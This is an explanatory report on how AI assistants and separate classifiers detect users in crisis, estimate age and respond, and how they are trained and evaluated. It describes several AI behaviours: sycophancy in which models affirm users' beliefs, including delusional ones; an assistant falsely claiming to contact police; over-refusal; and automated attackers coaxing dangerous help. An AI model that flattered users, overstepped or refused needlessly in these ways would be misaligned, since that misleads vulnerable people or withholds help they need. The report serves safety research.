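Two systems can detect that a user is in distress. One is the language model that writes the replies. Anthropic shapes the judgement of its model, Claude, through training and through standing instructions given before each conversation. The other is a classifier, a small AI model that scans the conversation and flags certain content. When Anthropic's classifier flags a conversation, a banner with helplines appears, regardless of what Claude has written.

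A separate classifier can usually trigger only a fixed action, but its developer can count its alarms and adjust its sensitivity without retraining the assistant. The assistant can respond in many more ways, for instance by asking a question. However, unlike the classifier, it tends to stay consistent with its own earlier replies, so it has more trouble changing course once a conversation has gone wrong.

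A flag does not always mean that the user is at risk. Anthropic designed its detection system to also flag conversations in which someone wants to help a friend in distress or is writing fiction with suicide as a major theme. Showing the banner to such a novelist is therefore not a false alarm, though it would be in a system designed to find suicidal users.

The best public evidence on how the two systems work together comes from Ash. Stamatis and colleagues took 20,000 conversations from September and December 2025 and had a language model read each one four times. The model identified 800 that might involve suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Ash's classifier had already flagged 456 of these. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and confirmed a risk in 80. In 77 of those 80, the assistant had offered crisis resources without help from the classifier.

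Even if all 456 of the classifier's flags were correct, it caught only 85% of the 536 real cases and missed 80. The assistant caught most of those. Stamatis and colleagues put the combined failure rate at 0.38%, or three in 800, but those 800 conversations include 264 in which the clinicians found no risk. Three in 80, or nearly 4%, is a better measure of how often the assistant fails when the classifier has already failed. All three failures involved self-harm without a confirmed suicide risk. Four of the six researchers work for Ash's maker, and the audit measured whether users received crisis resources, not whether the resources helped.

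### How ChatGPT estimates age

A user's age affects how an assistant should read their messages and how cautious it should be. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) describes a plan for a system that estimates which users are under 18, and the company began using it in January 2026.

The system starts with signals from the account. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists how long the account has existed, when the user is usually active, how their use changes over time and what age they have stated. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics they discuss. A model combines these signals to estimate whether the user is likely to be under 18. The estimate can override the date of birth the user gave at sign-up.

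OpenAI says the system defaults to the safer experience when it is not confident or has incomplete information. Since August 2026, this has been ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stricter content rules and optional parental controls. Users who state an age between 13 and 17 also go into it automatically, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

The estimate can change later, so ChatGPT may move an adult to the teen version after months on the ordinary one. The account stays active, and the user receives an email and a prompt to verify their age.

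Adults can appeal through Persona, an outside company that checks ages. Depending on the country, Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both. It deletes the images within seven days and sends OpenAI only a date of birth or an estimated age. Once someone has verified their age, OpenAI stops running age prediction on their account.

Defaulting to the teen version implies a judgement about which mistake is worse. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, of whom around 100 million are teenagers, so a user about whom nothing else is known has roughly a 10% chance of being a teenager. Under the caution threshold, restricting that user makes sense only if leaving a teenager unprotected is at least ten times as bad as restricting someone unnecessarily.

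### Teenagers taken for adults, and adults for teenagers

The only public figure for the first kind of mistake is second-hand. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's system at one point misclassified minors as adults about 12% of the time. With 100 million teenage users, that would leave 12 million in the adult version. OpenAI told the Journal that its system performs to industry standards and that no such system will ever be foolproof.

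TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults have been put in teen mode by mistake and see the checks needed to leave it as an invasion of privacy. OpenAI's published descriptions of the system do not include the rate of this error. Misclassifying 1% of adults would affect about 9 million people. If the system misclassified 5% of adults (a hypothetical figure) and correctly identified 88% of teenagers, about two thirds of the users in teen mode would be teenagers.

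Independent testers found that the system could miss even a direct statement of age. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version during many days of testing, even when the testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. The system that sets the account's age category did not act on information the conversational model had.

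This result seems to conflict with the promised default, since a new account has a short record and a user's claim to be 13 is a good reason for doubt. The testers' other habits may have looked adult, and the stated adult age may have counted heavily. The institute gets some of its funding from the AI industry and belongs to Common Sense Media, which reviews media and technology for families.

Anthropic requires Claude.ai users to be at least 18 and to confirm this when they sign up. If someone says in a conversation that they are younger, a classifier flags this for review, and Anthropic closes the account if it confirms that the user is a minor. In late 2025, the company was also developing a classifier for subtler signs of age. According to the Miami Herald, a privacy policy change that took effect on 8 July 2026 allows Anthropic to ask some users for proof of age.

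OpenAI and Anthropic therefore need different amounts of evidence about a user's age. An adult who is wrongly moved to a restricted version is inconvenienced but can undo the change with a selfie, so OpenAI can act on a guess. Losing an account is worse, so Anthropic has good reason to confirm a user's age before closing one.

### How many users show signs of a crisis?

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent and that 0.07% show possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania. Newer research, including work by Peart and colleagues in November 2026, still relies on these estimates. If the shares have not changed, a billion weekly users would include about 1.5 million people in the first group and 700,000 in the second, with some in both.

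The shares are smaller when OpenAI counts messages instead of users. About 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01% contain possible signs of psychosis or mania.

OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially, because small differences in measurement have a large effect on such rare events. Suppose a detector has a recall of r and wrongly flags a share f of other users. If a share b of users are really at risk, it will flag a share

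a = rb + f(1 − b)

of all users. Solving for b gives

b = (a − f)/(r − f).

Suppose 0.15% of users are at risk (b), and the detector flags 95% of them (r) and 1% of everyone else (f). It then flags 1.14% of all users, nearly eight times the true share. Researchers can correct for this if they know f exactly. But if f is really 0.9% and they assume 1%, the formula gives 0.04% instead of 0.15%, which leaves out more than two thirds of the people at risk.

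The base rate also depends on the product. Clinicians who read 600 randomly chosen conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot, found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six of them, or 1%. OpenAI's figure counts users over a week, so the two are not directly comparable, but it makes sense that people mention such thoughts more often to a mental health chatbot than to a general assistant.

### Why most alarms are false

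Consider the same detector, with 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, and a million weekly users of whom 0.15% are at risk:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At risk | 1,425 | 75 | 1,500 |
| Not at risk | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |

Only 1,425 of the 11,410 alarms (12.5%) are correct, barely better than the 11% in the earlier example with 80% recall. Catching more of the real cases therefore does little to make alarms more reliable. Reducing false alarms helps far more. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of safe users instead of 1%, about 59% of its alarms would be correct.

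Real detectors vary widely. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) compares classifiers from the health technology company Verily, OpenAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA on Verily's own collection of messages. The last column below applies their error rates to a base rate of 0.15%:

| Classifier | Recall | Safe messages wrongly flagged | Precision at a 0.15% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
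| Verily | 99% | 0.8% | 16% |
| OpenAI | 42% | 0.1% | 39% |
| NVIDIA | 76% | 24.4% | 0.5% |

OpenAI's classifier has the highest precision but misses more than half of the crises. Its precision is also very uncertain, because the test is consistent with a false-alarm rate anywhere from almost zero to 0.6%, and at 0.6% its precision would be only about 10%. Measuring such a low rate accurately requires a very large number of safe messages. Verily's classifier may have had an advantage because the test used Verily's own data.

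These error rates are for single messages, and false alarms build up as a person keeps writing. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of safe messages and someone sends 50 in a week. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39%.

To wrongly flag only 1% of such users in a week, the classifier could misjudge no more than about one message in 5,000. Errors on the same person's messages are likely to be related, so the share of users wrongly flagged would grow more slowly than this figure implies, but a low error rate per message can still mean a high one per user.

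The precision of the judge in the Ash study depends heavily on the base rate. The judge flagged 11 of the 600 randomly chosen conversations, including all six that the clinicians had confirmed, so its precision was 55%. If the base rate were 0.15% instead of 1%, the same error rates would give a precision of about 15%. Six cases are also too few to establish the judge's recall, which could be as low as 54%.

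### What can an alarm justify?

An alarm that is right one time in eight is accurate enough to justify showing someone a helpline number. Anthropic says in *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* that it would "rather offer support when it's not needed than miss an opportunity" to help. Users can dismiss the helpline banner for about two hours, and ignoring it doesn't affect their account.

*Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* cites a study of US primary care that calculated how precise a model for predicting suicide attempts would have to be for a response to be worth its cost. A safety plan and phone call were worth the cost if at least 0.8% of the patients the model flagged would go on to attempt suicide. For a course of cognitive behavioural therapy, the threshold was 1.7%.

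Calling the police is very different. Suppose that every police visit, needed or not, does a third as much harm as missing someone at risk (an invented figure), and that a visit always prevents the danger (a generous assumption). The caution threshold is then 33%, far above the detector's 12.5% precision. Sending the police after all 11,410 alarms would do as much harm as missing about 3,800 people, and the detector would still miss 75 people at risk. Doing nothing would do less harm, since it would mean missing 1,500 people.

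An alarm can correctly detect that somebody has expressed suicidal thoughts or plans without showing that they are about to act. Suicide is harder to predict over shorter periods because fewer people die in a day than in a year. *Suicide risk assessment* models this for patients who have left a psychiatric hospital, and estimates that clinicians would make about 77 false predictions of suicide for each correct one over a year, but at least 4,600 over a single day. These figures are for general risk assessments. A stated plan for tonight is much stronger evidence and could justify a much stronger response.

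After an alarm, an assistant can also ask the user directly about suicidal thoughts before doing anything drastic. Suppose 60% of users at risk say yes, compared with 1% of the others. (Both figures are invented, and the answers are assumed to be independent of the detector's errors.) A yes raises the probability of risk from 12.5% to about 90%. A no lowers it only to about 5%, still more than 30 times the base rate, because many people at risk conceal it. An assistant that gets a no therefore has reason to avoid drastic action, but it should still be careful.

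OpenAI has people review signs of serious risk before ChatGPT alerts a user's friend or relative. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adults name this contact. If an automated system detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact and encourages the user to reach out to that person directly. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message without any details of the chat.

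The detector in the example would raise more than 11 million alarms a week among a billion users, too many for people to review them all. A small team of reviewers can cope only if few people sign up or the system sends it only the strongest cases. A stricter cut-off reduces false alarms but misses more people who need help.

Alerts to parents may miss sudden crises. Testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new teen accounts linked to a parent's account, and no parent received an alert. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, so the institute suspects that the system relies more on history than on the severity of what a teenager says. A long history can make an alert more reliable, but interviews by Deisenhammer's team suggest that a suicidal crisis can develop within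 minutes.

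## How are assistants taught to respond to users at risk?

Developers write down how they want an assistant to behave, then train the model on example replies and on scores given to its own replies. By the developers' own measures, this has worked well. It works less well in long conversations and with users who want the assistant to agree with them, so some developers run a separate safety system alongside the model.

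### OpenAI's rules for adults and teenagers

OpenAI's public *Model Spec* (2025) sets out the rules for ChatGPT. The strictest have "root" authority, so neither users nor businesses that build on the model can switch them off. One root rule forbids the assistant from encouraging or enabling self-harm. If a user is in imminent danger, the assistant must always advise them to get immediate help.

The assistant should take the same approach when the user does not mention suicide but the context "strongly suggests a credible risk" to their safety or life. In one example, someone who has lost their job and cannot pay the rent asks where to buy an ordinary item that could be dangerous to a person in crisis. The approved reply expresses concern and suggests a helpline, without naming a shop.

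A small change in a message can change what counts as a good reply. Suppose a user believes that television newsreaders can read their thoughts. If the user seems calm, the assistant may explore the idea, for instance by asking whether the newsreaders ever say things that don't match those thoughts. If the user adds that this is becoming stressful, OpenAI marks the same reply as flawed because it ignores the distress. The better reply suggests talking to a clinician or someone the user trusts. The assistant should not agree in either case that the newsreaders are reading the user's mind.

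OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (December 2025) lists four commitments for users aged 13 to 17: put their safety first, encourage offline relationships and support, treat them as teenagers without condescending to them or treating them as adults, and set clear expectations. These can conflict. A 17-year-old who asks for help keeping something dangerous secret may feel that being treated like a teenager means being trusted with the decision. Safety takes priority in such cases, "even when it may conflict with other goals".

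### Picturing everyone who might send a message

Anthropic's equivalent document is a constitution for Claude, published in January 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that the company wanted to explain its reasons to the model instead of giving it a simple list of principles, so that the model could handle unfamiliar situations. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss the decision to favour practical judgement over rigid rules. Askell leads Anthropic's work on Claude's personality.

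Claude's constitution advises it to picture everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the best reply for all of them. This makes sense because a model that cannot tell the senders apart is in effect choosing a policy, since it will give them all much the same reply.

Suppose a user writes that they feel great after two nights without sleep and want the cheapest flight to Iceland tomorrow. Many people who send a message like this will have just finished exams or a run of night shifts. A few may be entering a manic episode, a period of abnormally high energy and poor judgement, and may badly regret the trip.

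To compare possible replies, imagine that 1,000 people send this message. Let the trip do 100 units of harm to each person who is manic. For everyone else, an unneeded remark about sleep costs 1 unit and an unneeded refusal costs 10. Suppose that a remark averts 30% of the harm to manic users and a refusal averts 40%, since they can book elsewhere. (All these figures are invented.) The total harm is then:

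| Reply | If 50 senders are manic | If 600 senders are manic |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flights | 5,000 | 60,000 |
| Find the flights, mention sleep and suggest a refundable fare | 4,450 | 42,400 |
| Suggest rest and do not look for flights | 12,500 | 40,000 |

On these figures, the remark is worth making if at least about 3% of senders are manic, but refusing is the best choice only if more than about 47% are.

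The message is adapted from an example in OpenAI's Model Spec, in which the user also claims to be getting "closer to universal truths" and to need to see the Northern Lights to "connect the final dots". The approved reply encourages the user to rest and talk to someone, and doesn't offer flights. Anthropic's method could lead to the same reply, because far fewer excited students would add those claims, so the user is less likely to be one.

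The method is only as good as the model's guess about who is likely to send a given message. A mental health app and a travel website could receive the same message from very different groups of people.

### When should an assistant raise a concern unasked?

The two documents differ most on this question. OpenAI gives fairly specific triggers for speaking up. If a user on a video call walks away from a lit stove, the assistant should say nothing, but it should warn the user if black smoke later rises from the pan. For self-harm, the trigger is a context that strongly suggests a credible risk.

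Anthropic's constitution leaves more to Claude's judgement. It asks Claude to offer relevant information by default and to care about people's long-term well-being, so Claude has a reason to mention problems that are well short of an emergency.

Neither approach clearly covers the cook who sleeps badly, eats little and has withdrawn from other people. Nothing in the conversation strongly suggests a risk to life. The Model Spec's advice to encourage people to seek support "when appropriate" is about mental health discussions, and this user is asking about pasta. Claude has more freedom to bring up the warning signs, as the support workers in Peart and colleagues' study would have wanted.

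OpenAI's triggers are easier for a reviewer to check. With a standard that depends on judgement, two users who give the same hints could get different replies, and it would be hard to say which reply broke the rules.

### The range of responses

The mildest response is to continue the task but word the answer more carefully. This has almost no downside, so even weak evidence that a user is at risk justifies it.

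The assistant can also ask users about their intentions. OpenAI's rules on illegal activity forbid asking this to decide whether to refuse. Someone planning a crime would probably lie anyway. When a user may be suicidal, a direct question can show concern as well as gather information, and some people will answer honestly.

Assistants can point users to help gently or urgently. OpenAI says ChatGPT gives local crisis resources, encourages people to contact professionals or loved ones, and directs them to emergency help in the most serious cases. The assistant can also leave out dangerous details, such as quantities and steps, while still discussing why someone is asking and explaining the general risks.

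In the more serious of Peart and colleagues' scenarios, the support workers wanted the assistant to pause the task and deal with the concern first. Pausing interrupts the user, so the assistant needs stronger evidence to do it than to add a kind sentence at the end of a recipe.

The most intrusive response is to alert someone else. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can receive alerts in limited high-risk situations, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI boosts mental health safeguards for teens*. Adults can name a trusted contact to be alerted. OpenAI's wider systems handle these alerts, and the Model Spec discourages the assistant from taking such steps itself. In one example, a user is frightened by a stranger outside their home, and OpenAI labels a reply in which the assistant claims to be contacting the police as "overstepping".

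### From written rules to behaviour

OpenAI first writes "taxonomies" to turn broad rules into training material. These are detailed guides to different kinds of sensitive conversation and to good and bad replies. More than 170 clinicians contributed to its 2025 work, some by writing ideal replies and others by rating replies from different models.

A model can learn from an ideal reply by trying to predict it word by word. If the model gives the expert's next word a probability of p, it receives a penalty of

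−ln p.

A word the model gave a 90% probability adds a penalty of 0.11, and one given 10% adds 2.3. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty, which makes replies like the expert's more likely.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies and a grader scores them. The grader is often another language model with a rubric, a list of what a good reply should include and avoid. In one common method, the model writes several replies to the same message, and training makes those with above-average scores more likely and those with below-average scores less likely. If three replies score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, the average is 0.6, so only the first becomes more likely. Anthropic uses its constitution in both kinds of training.

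The rubric has to reward helpfulness as well as caution, or the model will learn to refuse too often. OpenAI uses a method called "safe completions", which teaches the model to be as helpful as it can within safety limits, even if it can give only a partial or general answer. A grader could encourage this by multiplying a helpfulness score by a safety score. A detailed but dangerous answer might get 1 × 0 = 0, a flat refusal 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and a useful answer without the dangerous part 0.7 × 1 = 0.7.

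The mix of training conversations also affects how cautious the model becomes. If half of them involve an at-risk user, compared with 0.15% in real use, the odds of risk in training are about 666 times too high. A remark that indicates a 1% chance of danger in real use would then look like an 87% chance, unless the model had some other way to tell training from real use. Including ordinary conversations with similar wording helps correct this, just as street scenes with the pedestrian removed taught Luo and colleagues' driving planner when not to brake.

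Simulated users can supply situations that are rare in real conversations. OpenAI already trains its models against automated attackers that try to talk them into giving dangerous help. In one of its tests for GPT-6 Astra, half the prompts come from an attacker that wasn't used in training, which helps show whether the model can resist unfamiliar attackers. Training with simulated users in distress would need the same kind of check, because a model might learn to recognise sadness only as the simulator expresses it.

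### What improvements do developers report?

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares ChatGPT's default model before and after an update on 3 October 2025. Language models graded the replies. The scores show how often a reply complied with OpenAI's policies:

| Type of conversation | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Possible delusions, psychosis or mania | 27.3% | 92.6% |
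| Emotional reliance on the assistant | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Suicidal or self-harm intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Requests for self-harm instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |

The widely quoted rise from 27% to 93% comes from the first row. OpenAI built the test around cases its existing models handled badly, so the 27% does not mean that ChatGPT failed nearly three quarters of users with psychosis.

Choosing test cases from an older model's failures can also make a new model look better than it is. Suppose both models fail in 10% of conversations, and their failures are unrelated. On a test that contains only the older model's failures, the older model would score 0% and the new one about 90%, although neither is better overall.

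Failures on the psychosis and mania test fell by about 90%, from 73% of replies to 7%. OpenAI's other measures show smaller gains. OpenAI estimates that, in real use, replies that didn't meet its standards in challenging mental health conversations fell by 65%. Clinicians found 39% fewer undesired replies from the updated model than from the older GPT-4o in mental health conversations, and 52% fewer in conversations about suicide and self-harm.

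Clinicians also disagree about what a good reply is. Those who rated the same replies agreed 71% to 77% of the time, so training has no agreed target for about a quarter of replies. OpenAI calls this level of agreement "fair". Two clinicians who each approved 80% of the replies at random would still agree 68% of the time.

Peart and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 56% for Opus 4.1. The failure rate fell by about two thirds. Each company wrote its own tests, so comparing the 86% with the 93% doesn't show which assistant is safer.

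By the release of GPT-5.1, OpenAI had made tests covering psychosis, mania and emotional reliance a standard part of its pre-launch checks. It then turned to danger that emerges gradually, and in May 2026 it reported that safe replies had increased by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm and by 16% in those about harming others. A 50% increase could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%, so it is hard to judge how often the model still fails.

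OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports further gains in conversations where no single message reveals the danger. Astra also did better than its predecessor in all six categories of tests for under-18s, with the largest gains on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. The card also reports fewer unnecessary refusals, which matters because a model could score well on safety by refusing more often.

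### Why training can fall short

In 2025, OpenAI listed long conversations among the situations where its safeguards needed strengthening. One likely reason is that an early warning sign makes up less of the text as the conversation grows. Another is that the model tends to stay consistent with its earlier replies.

Long conversations would be riskier even if the model never got worse as the conversation went on, because each reply is another chance to fail. If 99.5% of replies are safe and failures are independent, about 61% of conversations with 100 replies will contain no failure. Raising that share to 95% would require a failure rate of about one reply in 2,000. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable on a set of difficult long conversations.

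Training can also reward agreement. People often like replies that take their side, and developers commonly use people's preferences to train a reward model, which predicts how much they will like a reply. In the standard formula, if replies A and B have rewards a and b, the chance that someone prefers A is

1/(1 + e^(−(a − b))).

Suppose users prefer a flattering reply to a frank one 65% of the time. The difference in reward is then ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62. Reinforcement learning favours the reply with the higher reward, while a penalty keeps the model close to its starting behaviour. If the penalty has strength λ, ideal training multiplies the odds of the flattering reply by

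e^(0.62/λ).

With λ at 0.1, this is a factor of about 490. A model that began by giving each reply half the time would end up flattering the user 99.8% of the time. A modest preference among users has become a nearly fixed habit. (The 65% and the value of λ are invented.)

Models tend to agree with users too readily. Peart and colleagues cite a study of 11 models whose replies endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human replies did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating others. Agreement is especially dangerous when the user is delusional. The Model Spec tells the assistant to affirm the person's feelings without affirming an unfounded belief, but rewarding a model for pleasing users encourages it to affirm the belief too.

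An assistant's replies can also change the risk it is trying to judge. Peart and colleagues describe interviews in which some users said follow-up questions led them back to the same worries and made conversations hard to end. Others said validating answers reinforced the views they already held. In a British survey of people who had used chatbots for their mental health, 20% said a chatbot had helped them avoid a potential crisis, while 9% said one had triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide. These are users' own accounts of cause and effect, but they suggest that replies can either raise or lower the risk.

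Small effects can add up over a conversation. If each reply made a user 2% more distressed, their distress would be 2.7 times as high after 50 replies, while a 2% decrease with each reply would reduce it to about a third. A grader who sees one reply at a time might not notice a change that small.

The effect may extend beyond a single conversation. In a three-week experiment with 1,364 American adults, people given a deliberately flattering assistant became nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. In a separate four-week study of 981 people, those who used an assistant more each day were lonelier and socialised less, but loneliness may also have led people to use it more.

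A model cannot learn from fixed transcripts how its replies affect a user, because the user's next message is the same whatever the model writes. The driving planner AutoVLA had a similar weakness, as its plans looked safer only until they controlled the car. A simulated user who reacts to each reply would be better practice, provided it reacts like real people in distress.

### Separate safety layers

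A safety layer is a system outside the main model that checks the conversation and can intervene. It may show a helpline banner, as Anthropic's does, or send a sensitive conversation to a different model, as OpenAI has done. It can also add instructions for the main model's reply.

In July 2026, Areias, Botelho and colleagues tested a layer of this last kind in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*. A small classifier reads each new message along with the earlier conversation. If it detects possible danger, a second model reasons about whether the danger is real or whether, for example, the user is exaggerating or describing something in the past. If the second model confirms the danger, the layer gives the main model a protocol for its next reply, based on clinical guidelines, suicide-screening questions and safety planning. The layer works with different models without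 retraining them.

The researchers, most of whom work for the health company Sword Health, created 200 fictional patients from real mental health posts on Reddit. A language model played the patients in conversations with GPT-5-chat and the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B. Each pair of conversations was identical until the layer first confirmed a danger, after which only one followed the protocol. Five psychologists judged the replies without knowing that the study was comparing two versions.

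| Estimated share of responses | GPT-5-chat, layer off | GPT-5-chat, layer on | Qwen, layer off | Qwen, layer on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate | 62.9% | 88.5% | 28.3% | 87.5% |
| Too weak | 31.5% | 6.2% | 63.9% | 4.3% |
| Ignored the danger | 1.6% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Too strong | 3.9% | 5.2% | 6.5% | 8.1% |

The layer brought the two models to nearly the same level, although Qwen had started far behind. It appears most useful for models with weak safety training. The size of the benefit is uncertain, and for GPT-5-chat it could be from 7 to 50 percentage points. The psychologists saw no clear loss of warmth in GPT-5-chat's replies, and Qwen's became slightly warmer.

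The layer detected 92% of the dangerous conversations, but in 35% of them it raised its first alarm at least one turn after the psychologists had first seen a danger. The psychologists often disagreed about exactly when the danger first appeared. Detection did not get noticeably worse as conversations grew longer, but the average conversation had only about 14 turns, and few had 19 or more.

The layer also wrongly flagged 15% of the safe conversations, which were probably harder to judge than everyday chats because they came from people writing about their mental health. At that error rate, with 0.15% of users at risk, fewer than 1% of alarms would be correct. On a separate set of single messages, the layer wrongly flagged 2% of the safe ones and caught 88% of the dangerous ones, which would make about 6% of alarms correct. The psychologists rated replies only in conversations where at least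 one of them had seen a real danger, so the study did not measure how the protocol affects people who do not need it.

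## How do assistants perform in tests with at-risk users?

The best assistants usually respond well when a user openly describes a crisis. Most of the models tested do much worse when the user only hints at trouble while asking for something else, and popular companion apps often make a simulated crisis worse. Nearly all of this evidence comes from scripted or simulated users, and language models did most of the grading.

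### Five remarks, together or scattered

Peart and colleagues wrote one everyday conversation and varied only the position of the signs of distress. In the script, a young person wants help replying to a friend, captioning holiday photos, cooking with pasta and an egg, and working out a budget. At turn 21 (a turn is one user message plus the assistant's reply), they ask for help planning a weekend away. The user makes the same requests in every conversation, whatever the assistant writes.

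One version of this script puts all five risk cues in the message at turn 21, and the other introduces them one at a time, at turns 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. The researchers wrote cues for depression, psychosis and domestic abuse, each at three strengths, which makes nine scenarios. In the mildest abuse scenario, the user mentions a boyfriend who dislikes them going out without him, says they are too sensitive, watches their spending and texts a lot when they are out.

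Two of the support workers independently chose the reply they would expect in each scenario. The options, from mildest to strongest, were no acknowledgement, empathy only, gentle signposting (suggesting that the user get help), firm signposting (telling the user to get help) and "safeguarding first" (dealing with the concern before the task). The two workers agreed in 15 of 18 cases, and the researchers used the milder expectation in the other three. Scattering the cues barely changed the workers' expectations, as only one worker lowered an expectation, in one scenario.

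The researchers ran more than 7,400 conversations with six models and scored the reply at turn 21:

| Model | Met the standard, cues together | Met the standard, cues scattered | At least gentle signposting, cues scattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
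| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |

A reply could show concern and still fail, because the support workers expected more than gentle signposting in eight of the nine scenarios. GPT-5.5, whose pass rate fell from 59% to 3%, usually offered some support but rarely went further. It put the user's safety ahead of the weekend plans in 31% of conversations when the cues appeared together, but in only one of 270 when they were scattered. Grok 4.3 more often missed the distress altogether, failing to acknowledge it in 57% of replies when the cues were scattered, up from 1% when they appeared together.

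Peart and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that developers may have concentrated on explicit crises, which are easier to write rules for and to defend in court. The second is that companies have different rules on raising a concern unasked, and OpenAI tells its models not to override what the user has asked for. The second explanation is still a guess. To test it, the researchers propose giving one model two sets of instructions, one to attend to the user's wellbeing and the other to help only with the request.

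### How far does the result reach?

The tests accessed the models through an API, the connection software developers use, with no standing instructions and step-by-step reasoning turned off. The ChatGPT and Claude apps add their companies' instructions, safety classifiers and sometimes memory, any of which could change the reply.

Scoring only turn 21 may also exaggerate the effect of scattering. An assistant that had already told the user to see a doctor at turn 16 might reasonably not repeat the advice five turns later, but it would be marked as failing. Scoring the strongest reply in each conversation as well would show how large the exaggeration is.

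The grader was a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which might favour replies from other Claude models. The rubric limits this risk by asking four yes-or-no questions and requiring the grader to quote the words that justify each yes. One researcher also scored 80 replies without knowing which version they came from, and agreed closely with the grader (a weighted kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). Favouritism seems unlikely to produce a gap as large as 87% against 3%.

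The wording of the cues explains a small part of the effect. The researchers had edited the five cues to read naturally as one message, so they repeated the experiment with the scattered cues joined without editing. They measured the difference with Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random reply to cues given together is stronger than a random reply to scattered cues, minus the chance that it is weaker. GPT-5.5's delta fell from 0.61 to 0.52 and Grok's from 0.75 to 0.66. The other four models' deltas changed by 0.04 or less.

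The results also come from a single script in English. Running it 100 times shows how much a model's replies vary, but not how other users would phrase things. An experiment by Jueqiao Liu's team, which Peart and colleagues cite, had a similar result with different material. Three assistants intervened appropriately in 87.5% of cases when a user disclosed suicide risk in one prompt, but in 50% when the same messages were spread over a five-turn conversation.

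The main tests took place in June and July 2026. The gains OpenAI reports for the newer GPT-6 Astra come from its own tests, so they are not comparable with these results.

### Advice that is safe for most people

An assistant can also harm someone with advice that would suit almost anyone else. A fasting plan poses little risk to most healthy adults but a serious risk to a person with an eating disorder, and a grader who knows nothing about the user will pass the plan.

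Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, measured how much such a grader misses. They put general questions about health and money to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Health and finance professionals invented profiles of people with low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable person had several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and a chronic illness. An LLM judge, OpenAI's o3, then scored each answer's safety from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for someone with a particular profile. The score depended on how likely harm was (p in the caution threshold), how severe it would be (H), and what safeguards the answer included.

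For highly vulnerable people, the score for the same answers fell from the generic 5 (safe) to 3 (somewhat unsafe). For people with medium vulnerability, it fell by about a point on health questions and hardly changed on money questions. For people with low vulnerability, the answers scored 5 to 6, so the generic score was slightly too low.

The models could not tailor these answers because the questions contained nothing about the person asking. In a second experiment, the researchers added one, three or five personal facts to each question. One version used the facts that professionals thought most relevant to safety, and another used the facts that users said they would be most likely to mention. Neither version fully closed the gap.

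An LLM judge might mark down any answer once it is told that the user is vulnerable. Kempermann and colleagues did not check the scores against a large set of human ratings, and they advise caution about the exact numbers. A later study that used the same scale on real conversations is somewhat reassuring, because the judge sometimes gave a higher score when given information about the user.

In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected the full ChatGPT histories of 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, including 15,555 conversations about health. A Gemini model scored the replies, and a conversation counted as high-risk if any reply scored 3 or less. Between 21% and 26% of conversations counted as high-risk, depending on the country.

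The judge then scored 5,657 of these conversations again, with notes on what the user had revealed in earlier ones, such as a chronic illness or a history of distress:

| Country | High-risk, history unknown | High-risk, history known |
|---|---|---|
| India | 29% | 44% |
| Brazil | 26% | 43% |
| Nigeria | 38% | 52% |
| Pakistan | 37% | 51% |

The first column is higher than the overall rates because people who had revealed health information tended to have riskier conversations. The score fell in 34% to 41% of conversations and rose in 12% to 14%, so the judge did not just lower every score. The high-risk share rose most for fitness and lifestyle advice, by 26 to 30 percentage points, once the judge knew about the user's conditions. This advice had looked among the safest without that information. Conversations about emotional wellbeing had the next-largest rise.

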